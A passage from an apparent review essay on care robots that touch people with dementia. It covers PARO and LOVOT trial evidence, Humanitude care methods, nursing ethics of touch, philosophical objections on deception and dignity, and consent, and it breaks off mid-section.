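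Both groups started with an agitation score of a little over 9. After 20 minutes it averaged 3.9 with PARO and 7.0 with the research assistant. The PARO group's score remained lower for the rest of the hour, but the difference was no longer significant, and PARO had no lasting advantage on the second day. Pain scores were also lower with PARO after 20 and 60 minutes on the first day (0.9 against 1.8 at 60 minutes), but no different on the second.

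This is the most encouraging result for a care home that wants a robot to keep Ruth company until a carer is free, because 20 minutes is about as long as she might have to wait. The pain scores are harder to interpret because observers judge pain from a patient's face, breathing and body, and from how easily she can be consoled, so a lower score may mean only that she looks calmer.

### Three sessions a week instead of one

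Staff shortages are one of the main reasons for buying care robots, so it matters whether PARO works without much help from staff. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, tested this in six Japanese group homes. Staff put PARO on the table in the common room, announced "PARO is here", and took it away after an hour. They helped residents reach it if necessary, and otherwise stepped in only if one resident kept it from the others. Some homes did this once a week for a month and others three times a week, but no home went without PARO.

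The researchers planned for 147 residents, but the pandemic stopped the trial early and they analysed 85, of whom 53 had one session a week and 32 had three. Care workers rated how severe each resident's symptoms were and how burdensome they found those symptoms. The burden score fell by 3.3 points more with three sessions than with one (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). Severity fell by 2.0 points more, but the interval ran from 4.1 points more to 0.2 points less, so the trial did not establish that three sessions improved residents' symptoms more than one.

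Even the result for burden is uncertain. Staff in the homes with three sessions reported much less burden from the start (5.8 against 9.5), and the staff who filled in the questionnaires knew how often residents had PARO sessions. A resident who is busy with PARO is easier to look after whether or not she feels better, so a lighter burden on staff is weak evidence of her comfort. Inoue and colleagues also could not measure how much each person used PARO, and they counted watching others play with it as taking part, so some of the benefit may have gone to people who never touched it.

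### The pooled estimates

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including children as well as people with dementia. For agitation, they pooled four trials, all using PARO, with 484 people in total. They found a reduction of 0.32 standard deviations, so the average person with PARO was calmer than about 63% of those without it. Three earlier reviews reported almost the same figure: one by Lu and colleagues, *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019), and *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

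| Review | Reduction in agitation, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abbott and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.61 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.64 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.56 |
| Kim and Jeon | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |

The agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it seems because they drew on many of the same trials. Only the newest review found no significant effect, and its estimate is barely lower than the others. Much of the difference probably comes from the statistical method. Kim and Jeon used a correction that widens the confidence interval when there are few trials, which is sensible with only four.

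The prediction interval for agitation, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.26 to 0.89. A care home that buys PARO might therefore see residents become somewhat more agitated or a good deal calmer. The certainty of this evidence was rated very low.

The reviews disagree more about other symptoms. Kim and Jeon found a significant improvement in neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad category including delusions, apathy and aggression (0.44, interval 0.03 to 0.84). When they left out one trial at a time, the result lost significance in five of the six cases. Fan and colleagues found almost no effect on such symptoms (0.09). Neither review found a significant benefit for depression or quality of life. Kim and Jeon concluded that the evidence does not yet support using care robots routinely, and that robots should supplement human care, with someone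 present to help.

### LOVOT and the baby without a face

LOVOT is a Japanese robot, 43 centimetres tall and warm to the touch, that can drive around a room by itself. Unlike PARO, it can approach a resident, though the resident still does the cuddling. Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, tried it with 42 residents of three Danish nursing homes. Twelve saw it individually for four weeks, and 30 saw it in small groups for 12 weeks. A member of staff led every session.

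The residents' well-being did not change to a clinically significant degree. Staff rated their facial expressions as more positive after sessions than before, but the same staff had run the sessions. The study also had no comparison group, so time with a favourite carer might have had the same effect.

The staff interviews are more informative about touch. Staff thought LOVOT eased the "skin hunger" of residents whom hardly anyone touched. One woman sat on the sofa cuddling it for its warmth and sounds. Another rocked it like an infant. One staff member suggested that residents might find it easier to relate to LOVOT than to people because, as with a dog, they only have to pet it, whereas "the rest of us always demand something". If that is right, a robot that strokes people could lose part of this appeal, because people have to respond in some way to being stroked.

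Sumioka, Yamato and colleagues built a more demanding robot, described in *A Minimal Design of a Human Infant Presence* (2021). HIRO, also known as Hiro-chan, is a 30-centimetre cloth baby with no face and the recorded voice of a one-year-old. It often laughs when someone lifts or rocks it, and often cries when it lies still in a lap or when someone only talks to it. It starts in a negative mood, so it tends to cry at first. The designers left out the face because they expected people to imagine one. Some people with dementia had said that one of the team's earlier robots smiled, although it could not.

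Sumioka and colleagues gave HIRO to 11 care-home residents and a similar robot with a smiling face to ten others. A familiar staff member soothed the robot like a real baby and handed it over. About a minute later, she asked the resident to look after it because someone needed her help. The researchers realised that residents might feel obliged to agree, so she stayed in the room with half of them and could take the robot back. The residents accepted HIRO, and the researchers found no significant difference between the versions with and without a face. *The Use of Robotic Technology in the Healthcare of People* reports that people talked and sang to HIRO, caressed it, hugged it and rocked it.

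HIRO's crying is even harder to ignore than the Hyodol doll's requests for a pat. Someone who thinks HIRO is a real baby may pick it up out of worry and keep holding it long after her arms are tired.

### Residents who refused or became upset

Seven of the 70 people Dinesen and colleagues considered for their study did not like LOVOT. Takayanagi and colleagues report that at least one person in ten usually refuses to interact with such devices. These are rough figures from small groups, but they suggest that a robot that stroked every resident of a 70-bed home would touch several people who did not want to interact with it.

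Some residents who accepted a robot also became upset. In Denmark, one man reacted violently after being with LOVOT, and staff quickly took him away. Other residents cried, one of them apparently from happiness. Dinesen and colleagues mention an earlier review in which PARO made some people fearful, angry or agitated. The reviewers wondered whether bad experiences with animals were to blame. According to Lu and colleagues, people in a Spanish trial of PARO and the humanoid Nao became less apathetic but more irritable, so a robot that rouses a withdrawn person may overexcite someone else.

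The best evidence that PARO may anger some residents comes from the Australian trial. In weeks one and five, residents with PARO showed more anger than residents in usual care. In week five, they also showed more anger than residents with the switched-off seal. The differences were small, and some could be due to chance because the trial measured so many outcomes. By week ten, they were no longer significant. Perhaps residents got used to a toy that moved and made noises, which would be a reason to introduce any robot slowly.

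People who are already distressed may benefit least. Bradley, Shanker and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, describe a further analysis of the Australian data, in which residents with less agitation and milder cognitive impairment gained more from PARO. The researchers who ran that analysis recommended restricting PARO to people with low to moderate agitation. In a Norwegian trial, however, only participants with severe dementia had a better quality of life with PARO. Trained nurses led those sessions in groups, so their company may have helped.

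The finding on agitation raises doubts about using robots to comfort people. A robot would consider stroking Ruth because she is crying, but people who are very agitated seem to respond worst even to a robot that only lies in their lap.

### How trained carers lead up to a touch

Human carers upset people with dementia too. A woman who doesn't understand that a carer is changing her clothes may feel only that a stranger is pulling at her. *Technical Challenges for Smooth Interaction With Seniors With Dementia* (Sumioka, Shiomi and colleagues, 2021), written by roboticists and a doctor, describes inappropriate communication as a main cause of agitation and similar symptoms. It examines whether robots could copy Humanitude, a care method that Yves Gineste and Rosette Marescotti devised in 1979 and that more than 600 hospitals and nursing homes in Europe have introduced.

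Humanitude divides touch into pleasant touch that builds a relationship, such as a handshake or hug; necessary touch, which may be uncomfortable; and aggressive touch, such as pulling, which is never acceptable. Before touching anyone, a carer makes sure that the person has noticed her and seems willing. The usual order is as follows:

1. **Gaze.** The carer approaches from the front and brings her face level with the person's or lower, often only 20 to 30 centimetres away. She holds eye contact for at least half a second, because people with dementia may take longer to notice someone.
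2. **Speech.** She starts talking within two seconds, since a silent stare is unsettling. Her voice is calm, low and slow. She asks the person to move by herself if she can, then says what she is about to do, and describes it while she does it.
3. **Touch.** She starts with the upper arm, shoulder or back, supports an arm from below and doesn't grab it from above. Her fingertips land first and then her palm, like an aeroplane. She strokes slowly over a large area and firmly enough that the touch doesn't seem reluctant or sexual.
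4. **Leaving.** She lifts her hand away in the reverse order, says something good about the time they spent together and promises to come back.

Humanitude carers avoid touching the hands or face first, because these sensitive areas take up far more space in the brain's map of the body than the arms or back do. Starting there could startle people. This is a reason for a robot not to begin by grasping Ruth's hand, although she could still choose to take a hand that it held out. The laboratory robot Cody touched students' forearms from above, which is closer to the approach that Humanitude carers avoid.

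Some studies report large falls in aggressive behaviour with Humanitude, but Sumioka and colleagues describe its scientific validation as still in its infancy. Even if it works, nobody knows how much each step contributes. Most of the benefit may come from the careful approach rather than the touch itself, so a robot that copied only the stroke might help very little.

### What a robot would need to copy it

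Current robots can stroke a person slowly with a warm hand, but detecting how the person responds is harder. Sumioka and colleagues point out that software for reading facial expressions is trained mostly on younger adults posing for a camera. People with dementia may move their faces very little, and some respond in unusual ways, such as blinking. New carers often miss these signals or cannot tell them from accidental movements. A robot that missed them could keep stroking someone who was trying to make it stop.

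The robot would also need to understand the speech of people with dementia, which differs from other people's, and to speak in a voice they find comforting. Talking has become easier since 2021, now that robots such as Abi can use a language model to hold conversations. But a robot should also describe what its arm is doing, including when something goes wrong, which a prepared script would not cover.

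The distance is also difficult for a robot. Humanitude carers put their faces 20 to 30 centimetres from the other person's. In one experiment that Sumioka and colleagues cite, people began to react when a hand came within about 20 centimetres of their face. A heavy robot leaning in that close would have little margin for error, and a frightened person would have little space to move away.

The roboticists agree with Humanitude that speech should come before touch. They cite a later experiment in which volunteers preferred a robot that spoke before touching them, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found at Georgia Tech. The volunteers did not have dementia, so it remains unclear which order people with dementia would prefer.

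Sumioka and colleagues thought robots were not ready to be the main carer. They proposed that robots first watch and teach human carers, then assist them, and take over only much later. For example, a robot could describe each step of the care aloud while a human makes eye contact and does the touching. This would help because carers find it hard to keep talking in this way and need one to three months of training to do it continuously.

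### From stroking a robot to being stroked by one

No robot in the trials reviewed here initiated touch with people with dementia. CuDDler, a robot teddy bear included in Abbott and colleagues' review, came closest because it could invite a hug. In their paper on Humanitude, Sumioka and colleagues call for tests with people who have dementia before anyone applies the laboratory findings on robot touch in care.

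The PARO trials cannot fill this gap, mainly because residents chose when to touch the robot. The average benefit therefore comes from contact they wanted at the time. A robot that initiates touch has to choose these moments itself, and it will sometimes choose badly.

A mistake would also do more harm if the robot initiated the touch. A resident who doesn't care for PARO can ignore it, but one who doesn't want a robot stroking her arm has to endure it or fight it off. PARO could therefore have little effect on average without doing much harm, whereas a stroking robot with the same average effect might be comforting some people and frightening others.

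Stroking a robot also feels different from being stroked by one. A woman who strokes a robotic seal with her palm hardly stimulates her C-tactile fibres, because these lie mainly in hairy skin. Her pleasure probably comes more from the soft fur, the warmth, the weight in her lap or the feeling that she is looking after something. A robot that stroked her forearm would stimulate the fibres but provide few of these comforts.

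Researchers also left out many of the people for whom robot-initiated touch would be riskiest. Inoue and colleagues asked staff which residents disliked animals or soft toys, then watched how residents reacted to PARO and excluded anyone who showed an aversion to it. The staff who chose residents for HIRO picked mostly people who already took part in the home's activities. In the Australian trial, research assistants asked for each resident's verbal agreement before every session. These precautions were considerate, but a robot that roams a lounge in the evening will also meet residents who dislike it, rarely join activities or have not agreed to a session.

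A serious objection to making every robot wait for people to reach out is that those too weak or too impaired to do so may go without affectionate touch altogether, and they may have the most skin hunger. Inoue and colleagues excluded such people by admitting only residents who could recognise PARO and take hold of it. Nothing in the trials suggests that they would dislike a robot's touch, but evidence that it would help them is missing, and they are among the least able to push the robot away.

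For Ruth, the trials support putting something soft within her reach rather than stroking her arm. If she were too weak to reach for it, a carer could lift her hand onto the seal's back and see whether she left it there.

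## Touch in nursing ethics, and whether a machine can offer it

A carer who lifts Ruth's hand onto a robot seal has to judge whether Ruth wants contact and how she will interpret it. Nurses make this judgement all day, and since the late 1950s researchers have studied how they make it. Their findings give some idea of what a robot would have to get right. Several philosophers think a robot's caress would be wrong even if it got all that right.

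### Why nurses comfort people by touch

*Touch, communication and affect* (Buono et al., 2025) reviewed 36 studies of touch in health care, 21 of them about nursing. Nurses in these studies held patients' hands or patted their backs to reinforce something kind they had said, or because words weren't enough. They also reached out instinctively when somebody became distressed. Patients said that such touches made them feel supported and respected and showed them that somebody was there. Some patients in intensive care longed to be touched in this way.

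Estimates of how often affectionate touch occurs in nursing vary widely. One nursing study that Chen and colleagues cite found it in 42% of encounters, while McCann and McKenna's hospice study found that it made up fewer than 5% of touches. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts encounters and the second counts individual touches, and one encounter can include many touches. Affectionate touch is also brief. In one study that found it in over 40% of encounters, it took up 1 to 5% of the time that nurses spent touching people.

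Parviainen and Pirhonen (2017), in *Vulnerable Bodies in Human–Robot Interactions*, argue that older people need touch so much that ethicists should discuss a right to it. Human rights principles protect people's bodies from interference but do not explicitly mention a right to non-sexual touch. Parviainen and Pirhonen also cite Langland and Panicucci, who found that the more confused older people are, the less touch they get. A right to touch could hardly oblige a particular nurse to caress a particular patient, but it could oblige a care home to give its staff enough time to sit with people.

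### When a comforting touch oversteps

Codes of conduct give nurses only general guidance on touch. The code of the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses in the United Kingdom, requires them to get consent before they act, uphold people's dignity and keep clear professional boundaries. It does not list which comforting touches are acceptable, so nurses have to judge that case by case.

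Many researchers use Ebersole and Hess's map of the body. The hands, arms, shoulders and back form a social zone, where touch is usually safe. The mouth, wrists and feet form a consent zone; the face, neck and front of the body a vulnerable zone; and the genitals an intimate zone. Patients tend to want touch in the vulnerable and intimate zones only when it is strictly necessary. The map is a rough guide at best, since the hospice patients also disliked some touches on the shoulder. It also leaves a robot little room for error, because a hand stroking Ruth's forearm only has to slide a few centimetres too far to reach her wrist.

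Patients also told researchers that affection done badly can feel like control, and sometimes it is control, as when a nurse takes a patient's hand and gently steers him to where he needs to go. One group of researchers in Buono and colleagues' review concluded that even a comforting touch can deeply distress a patient if the nurse has not first built closeness and got the patient's agreement. A robot may not have built that closeness if residents know it only as a machine that passes through the lounge.

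Who does the touching also matters. Patients of both sexes in one study preferred a woman's touch, and male nurses in another said touching patients was difficult because they feared accusations of sexual misconduct. It is unclear whether people would feel the same unease about a robot with a man's voice.

Patients want nurses to touch them in a professional manner, neither so slowly that the touch lingers nor so quickly that the nurse seems embarrassed. This should worry designers who choose a stroking speed from research on pleasant touch, because a slow caress may feel pleasant on the skin and still be too intimate from a nurse or a machine.

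### How nurses judge the moment

Nurses look for signs that a patient is willing, such as an open posture or welcoming eye contact, or unwilling, such as a slight tilt away from the hand. Good nurses go in small steps and watch the patient's response before continuing. Patients having chemotherapy felt respected when the nurse followed their pace. One patient said that having a feeding tube put in through her nose was unsettling, even though she had been through it before, because the nurse only followed the textbook procedure. Patients in another study called this kind of care "robotic".

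Parviainen and Pirhonen give the example of a nurse who is showering a resident, notices a slight tremble and adjusts what she is doing. They argue that a robot might measure the resident's pulse and skin temperature but could not understand what the shower is like for her. They wrote this in 2017, and software has since become much better at interpreting scenes. A robot would still have to work out whether the resident is trembling from cold, fear or Parkinson's disease, and nurses sometimes get this wrong too.

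A robot could have an advantage over nurses in monitoring a patient's face during touch. Nurses often stand behind or beside a patient and so miss his expressions. Bunzel and colleagues saw pairs of nurses solve this by having one watch the patient while the other used her hands. A robot could do both jobs if a camera across the room filmed the person's face while the arm moved, and if the software could interpret his expressions.

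Touching patients more is not a sign of better judgement. Nurses with less than two years' experience gave significantly more affectionate touch than their senior colleagues, and expert physiotherapists appear to touch patients less than novices do but communicate more with each touch. Care homes would therefore learn very little from a company's report of how many hugs its robots gave.

Most of this evidence comes from people who could describe their reactions. Buono and colleagues included only studies of such patients, and just 13 of the 36 studies recorded patients' views in their own words. Nurses' rules of thumb may therefore be least reliable for patients with advanced dementia, and those are the patients with whom a robot would most need such rules.

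### Whether comfort and practical care can be separated

Wilbur Watson, a sociologist who studied the nursing of older people, first divided touch into instrumental and affectionate. Most later researchers kept this division and assumed that only affectionate touch communicates anything. Buono and colleagues think this is a mistake. A physiotherapist helping someone walk may rest her free hand on his back to make him feel secure, and a nurse may hold a patient's hand while she puts in a drip.

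In these examples, the comfort still comes from a second touch that the task does not require. Buono and colleagues argue that the practical touch itself also communicates. A nurse can help someone out of bed quickly or slowly, with a firm or light grip, and the person may feel cared for or hurried as a result. Researchers have hardly studied these differences. In the chemotherapy study, patients did not distinguish touch meant to comfort them from touch that was part of a procedure.

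If Buono and colleagues are right, a care home cannot avoid the problem by limiting its robots to practical touch. A robot that washes Ruth's arm with a hard, fast grip will make her feel like an object, whatever its designers intended.

But the division between practical and affectionate touch is still useful for deciding whether a robot should touch somebody at all. Ruth stays dirty if nobody washes her, but if the robot doesn't stroke her arm, she loses only whatever comfort that would have given her, and a carer may be able to provide it later. Purpose also matters to the people being touched, since the students whom Chen and colleagues' robot wiped responded differently to the same motion depending on what it was for. Even so, practical touch may not be emotionally neutral.

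### The argument that a robot's affection deceives

Nurses' reasons for comforting touch assume that the person who touches means it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2014), in *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?*, object that robots may be able to hold someone's hand but cannot empathise. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, turn this objection into an argument that using robots for emotional care is unethical. It runs roughly as follows:

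1. People who care for someone take her hand or stroke her brow because they feel for her and share her frailties.
2. A robot feels nothing and has no such frailties.
3. So anyone who feels cared for when a robot strokes her is mistaken about the robot, perhaps without realising it.
4. People want others to care about them in reality, and a false belief that somebody does is not in their interests.
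5. To set out to give people this false belief, even to make them happier, is to treat them as objects to manipulate.

To support the claim about people's interests, Sparrow and Sparrow use Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give someone a completely convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to spend their lives in it, apparently because they want more than pleasant experiences.

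Sparrow and Sparrow also doubted that any robot could hold an adult's interest for more than a few hours. Talking robots such as Abi have weakened this practical objection. The ethical argument does not depend on that objection, and a more convincing robot would deceive more people.

The weakest step is the inference that comfort from a robot must depend on a false belief about it. People find massage chairs relaxing without thinking that the chairs care about them. In the Australian trial of PARO, residents seemed to enjoy the switched-off seal about as much as the working one. People can also enjoy an illusion while knowing it is one. Mark Coeckelbergh compares social robots to a magic show, in which the audience plays along with the magician. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people might enjoy a robot without any delusion, but compare this to having an interesting view from the window,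 a poor substitute for human contact. But a person who can't leave her bed may value a good view very much, and nobody would call it unethical to give her one.

Pets are a harder case for Sparrow and Sparrow, because a cat comforts people without understanding grief or death. They reply that animals at least have needs and desires, so relationships with them involve real demands. That difference is real, but it shows only that robots are worse companions than cats.

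The dolls that care homes give to people with dementia support both sides of the argument. They show that an object without needs or feelings can comfort someone, but James and colleagues found that many people came to believe their doll was a real baby. These people tried to feed it, and some were prepared to give up their own bed for it.

Philosophers disagree about whether cases like this count as deception. According to Sorell and Draper, a robot's designers deceive someone only if they intentionally make her believe that the robot is a real human or animal, and the deception is wrong only if they use it to manipulate her for their own ends. Sharkey and Sharkey reply in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020) that people can be deceived without anyone intending it, as the doll's owners were. They think such deception is wrong when it causes harm, but that it can also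 be harmless or even helpful.

Harm is the better test for a robot that touches people, because a resident who thinks a machine loves her is affected in the same way whatever its designer intended. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that she might neglect her friends, worry about the robot, follow its bad advice or tell it secrets. Her family might visit less because they think she has company. These risks are plausible, but Sharkey and Sharkey give no figures for how often they occur.

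### The argument that robots replace human contact

Sparrow and Sparrow's second argument is about money and staffing, and would apply even if nobody misunderstood what a robot is:

1. Frail older people need human company, and many get it mainly from those who wash, dress and feed them or clean their rooms.
2. Care homes are under pressure to save money, and most of their costs are wages (75 to 80% in Australian homes for people with high needs when Sparrow and Sparrow wrote).
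3. Managers will therefore use robots to employ fewer people, whatever the designers intend.
4. So residents will lose human contact, of which they already have too little.

One reply is that robots could give carers more time for people. Parviainen and Pirhonen imagine a robot that does the heavy lifting while a nurse keeps her hands on the patient to support and reassure him. Sparrow and Sparrow would welcome this but doubt that managers would keep the same number of staff once they had the robot.

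Sparrow and Sparrow offer this as a prediction, and the evidence from robots already in use is thin. In *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe their project with PARO in a Canadian care home, where staff or researchers sat with residents while they used the robot. When the researchers came back to collect it after the project ended, they found that staff had been leaving it with residents unsupervised. This case comes from a single home and doesn't show that anyone lost their job, but it does show how a robot can replace human company without anyone planning it.

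If affectionate touch takes up a few per cent of the time that nurses spend touching people, a robot that took over all of it would make few nurses redundant and save managers little money. A robot that washed and dressed people could save far more in wages, and it would also remove the occasions on which most comforting touches happen. The replacement argument is therefore stronger against robots that wash people than against robots that comfort them.

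However, a comforting robot could also reduce human contact by quickly calming residents who cry or call out, because carers would then have less reason to go to them. A home that measured only agitation would record this as a success.

Human contact is not always kind. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* that overworked carers sometimes mistreat residents, while robots do not get angry or tired. A robot is better than a carer who loses their temper, but a home with abusive carers should deal with them first.

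Defenders of robots also argue that, without a robot, some residents might not be touched at all. Sparrow and Sparrow object that society could pay for more carers instead. They are right when a government or a care home is setting its budget, but hiring more carers is not an option at seven in the evening, when the two on shift are both busy. It can be reasonable for the robot to comfort Ruth that evening, even if the home would be wrong to count on the robot when planning its staffing.

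### The argument that a machine's caress offends dignity

In *Robots in aged care* (2015), Sparrow describes a nursing home run entirely by machines. Its residents laugh and chat with their robot companions, and nobody from outside has entered the building for five years. He argues that they are badly off even though they are happy:

1. How well someone's life goes depends on more than how happy she is. It would be a terrible way to care for people to keep them in constant ecstasy on a morphine drip.
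2. It also depends on recognition, meaning relationships in which others acknowledge her as a particular person and a valued member of a community, and on respect, meaning that others give her aims equal weight.
3. Robots have no inner lives and are not vulnerable as people are, so they can provide neither.
4. People in the care of robots alone therefore lack two important goods, even if they never notice.

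This is a strong argument against a home without people, but it doesn't show that a single caress from a robot is wrong. An electric blanket provides no recognition either, and nobody finds it insulting. A robot's caress would be worse than a blanket only if it were presented as human affection or replaced it, so this part of the dignity argument depends on the other two.

How much a human is involved in the caress also matters. Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) point out that the effect of robotic care on dignity depends on whether the robot provides the care itself, assists a carer or has a human operator. A human operator controlled Alter-Ego's handshake in Milan, so it could express recognition in a way that the same movement by an autonomous robot could not.

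Another complaint about dignity, which does not depend on deception or replacement, is that robots treat people as things. Parviainen and Pirhonen use "objectification" to mean pushing, lifting or draining a body in care without regard to how the person experiences it. Humans do this too, but a robot that strokes people's arms without checking whether they want it would objectify them every time.

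The other concern is that giving adults cuddly robots treats them like children. Hung and colleagues describe a woman who loved playing with PARO in a group, while her son found it embarrassing. After the family talked about it, he accepted that it was her choice. Two women in the same researchers' LOVOT study said such robots were for people who were "more needy". According to Deusdad (2024) in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, men seem to find pet robots harder to accept than women do.

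Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and human dignity*, separates the dignity that all humans have and cannot lose from kinds that come in degrees. A robot cannot take away a person's worth, but it can embarrass her or ignore her wishes. She is usually a better judge of whether it has done so than a relative such as her son.

### What people object to when researchers ask them

Sparrow and Sparrow say older people themselves should decide. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group spends time hearing from roboticists and their critics before voting, with better human care among the options. They expect such a group would reject most of the proposed robots. Existing surveys are much simpler, and their results depend heavily on whom researchers asked and what they asked about.

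Bradwell and colleagues surveyed 67 visitors to an exhibition, with an average age of 28, after they had handled robot pets including PARO. When asked an open question, 60% said they had no ethical concerns, and 58% would have bought a robot pet for an older relative. The visitors also rated a list of possible concerns from 1 to 7. Unequal access because of cost scored highest (4.7), followed by using robots for carers' convenience (4.0). Infantilising people and deceiving them each scored just under 3.5, and reduced human contact scored 3.1.

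In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) surveyed 825 adults in the United States, with an average age of 64. They got a much more negative response when they asked how comfortable people would be, if they had dementia, with their main carer letting them believe that an artificial companion was human.

| | Aged under 65 | Aged 65 and over | Everyone |
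| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncomfortable with the false belief | 64% | 73% | 69% |
| Doubted that a talking companion would make them less lonely | 58% | 76% | 69% |

Neither survey asked about touch. Bradwell's visitors were thinking about robot animals for somebody else, while Berridge's respondents imagined being misled themselves, about something more serious. Neither group is typical of care home residents. Bradwell's visitors had chosen to attend an exhibition about technology and relationships, and 95% of Berridge's American respondents were white and most had a degree.

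Smaller studies suggest that older people do share some of the philosophers' worries. In one that Bradwell and colleagues cite, 25 older people and family carers mentioned stigma, privacy, infantilising, the replacement of human carers and cost. Deusdad reports that older people who don't need care are often reluctant to accept companion robots, partly because the robots seem inauthentic, and prefer robots that do something useful. Trainee care workers are more favourable. The 2,365 trainees in one survey rated companion robots as more beneficial than robots that monitor or assist people, and saw little risk of harm.

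These surveys are relevant to deception, though they don't settle whether the philosophers are right, since a majority can be wrong about what is good for people. About three in ten of Berridge's respondents were comfortable with the false belief, so a care home can't assume how a resident would feel about it and would do better to ask people while they can still answer.

### What changes when the robot moves first

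Most of these objections apply to any companion robot. PARO can mislead people, take the place of visitors and make an adult feel like a child without initiating touch. A home that considers these risks serious enough to ban robots from initiating touch should also reconsider its robot pets.

The objection about deception is stronger when the robot starts the touch. When somebody takes a crying woman's hand, she understands that he has noticed her and wants to help. A robot that takes her hand gives the same impression, even if it never claims to care. The impression is weaker if the robot holds out a hand and waits. If she picks up a robotic seal from the table, the seal has done nothing to suggest that it cares about her.

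One objection to robots touching people is that it objectifies them. This objection applies to washing and lifting as well as to caresses. It is strongest when the robot initiates the touch, because someone who reaches out herself has chosen the touch and its timing.

A cat that climbs into someone's lap also starts the contact, and people rarely find this undignified. But a cat is small and usually leaves when pushed off, and most people have known cats all their lives. The comparison would not do much to justify a robot starting the contact unless people could send the robot away about as easily.

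The most direct objection to robots that initiate touch comes from nursing research. Even people who truly care about a patient can frighten him by touching him at the wrong moment or without his agreement. A robot would therefore need to choose the right moment and have the patient's agreement, whether or not it has feelings.

### Two residents and the same hand

> Edith has dementia. Her husband Frank died six years ago. When the robot comes into the lounge she smiles, calls it Frank and asks where it has been. A few minutes later she begins to cry.

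If the robot strokes Edith's hand, she will think that Frank has come back to comfort her. This is not deception under Sorell and Draper's definition, because no designer meant her to think it. Under Sharkey and Sharkey's definition she is still deceived, and stroking her hand makes the deception worse, because Frank would have done the same. She may expect him to kiss her, or wonder why his hand is so stiff. If someone then tells her the truth, she may grieve for him again.

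Residents mistake human carers for their husbands too, and a kind carer may well hold Edith's hand without correcting her. Edith would be wrong about who was holding her hand but right that somebody cared about her, whereas with the robot she would be wrong about both. British principles for robotics suggest that the robot should make clear it is a machine, but if it told Edith, she might not understand or might forget within a minute.

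She may still be happier for half an hour, and some people would accept that trade-off. But most people in Berridge's survey said they would be uncomfortable if a carer let them believe something less intimate than this. Unless Edith made clear earlier that she would not mind, the robot should not stroke her, and a carer should come. If she has already taken its hand, pulling away could hurt her more than staying still until the carer arrives.

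The case would be much worse if the company had given the robot Frank's face and voice. The resemblance would then be deliberate, and even Sorell and Draper might call it deception. Deusdad reports that older people are especially likely to reject humanoids that imitate a particular person.

> Maria is 79 and has Parkinson's disease but no dementia. She sleeps badly. At two in the morning she asks the robot to hold her hand, and adds that she knows perfectly well it's only a machine.

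The deception argument has almost no force here. Sparrow and Sparrow could say that part of Maria's mind responds to the robot as if it cared. This may be true, but people also cry at films without being deceived about them. The argument would become relevant again only if the robot told her that it loved her.

The dignity argument supports letting Maria hold the robot's hand. She has said what she wants, and refusing because others find it undignified would treat her like a child. She has also chosen the touch and the moment, so nobody is handling her like an object.

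The possibility that the robot is replacing human contact is harder to dismiss. Sparrow warns that people adapt to poor circumstances by wanting less. Maria may be asking the robot because she has learned that nobody else comes at night. She might also prefer the robot because it doesn't sigh or have eleven other people to see. The robot cannot tell from her request which explanation is right. It can hold her hand, and in the morning a staff member can ask whether she would have liked a person to come.

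## Consent to being touched

Maria knew she was talking to a robot when she asked it to hold her hand, so her permission was about as clear as anyone's could be. But she didn't say how long it should hold on, whether it could also stroke her hand, or whether it could do the same the next night without being asked.

*Consent* to touch is permission from someone who gives it freely, understands what the robot proposes to do and can withdraw it. It also requires *capacity*, the ability to make that particular decision at the time. Maria has capacity, but many people who encounter care robots lack it and need other safeguards. Lintvedt (2022), in *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, asks who is consenting, how they consent and what they consent to.

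### What the person has to understand

Maria needs to know the facts that could change her mind about being touched, including whether a person is steering the robot or watching through it, where it will touch her and for about how long, what it records, and how to make it stop. She doesn't need to know how its motors work, just as she doesn't need to know a nurse's training record before taking the nurse's hand.

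In *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), Lintvedt argues that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or even impossible to get, because people struggle to understand what the robots intend and can do. Often people can give no more than a simple yes or no. The argument is persuasive about agreeing to live with a robot for a year, but ten minutes of hand-holding is much easier to understand, and a simple yes or no may be all that Maria needs to give.

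But some hidden features matter even for ten minutes. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn’t Power*, point out that a robot can close its eyes and keep watching through other cameras, and that it may be able to hand something over but not take it back. If Maria assumes that the robot's fingers will open when she tugs, as a person's would, and they don't, the touch she got is not the one she agreed to.

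Rosén and Geiskkovitch (2025), in *Reimagining Informed Consent in Human-Robot Interaction*, trace such mistakes to robots' human-like bodies and behaviour, which lead people to expect the wrong things and trust the machine too much. Their RoboConsent framework is meant to make getting consent clearer and more centred on the user. Kataoka (2025), in *Rethinking trust and consent in human-robot interactions*, reports that Rosén is now applying it to real interactions, so it is too early to know how much it helps. For touch, a demonstration would probably teach people more than a form. A carer could let the robot take her own hand, then pull away so that Maria sees the robot's fingers open.

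### How far a yes extends

People usually give permission in vague words. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes that robots store each permission as six items:

C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

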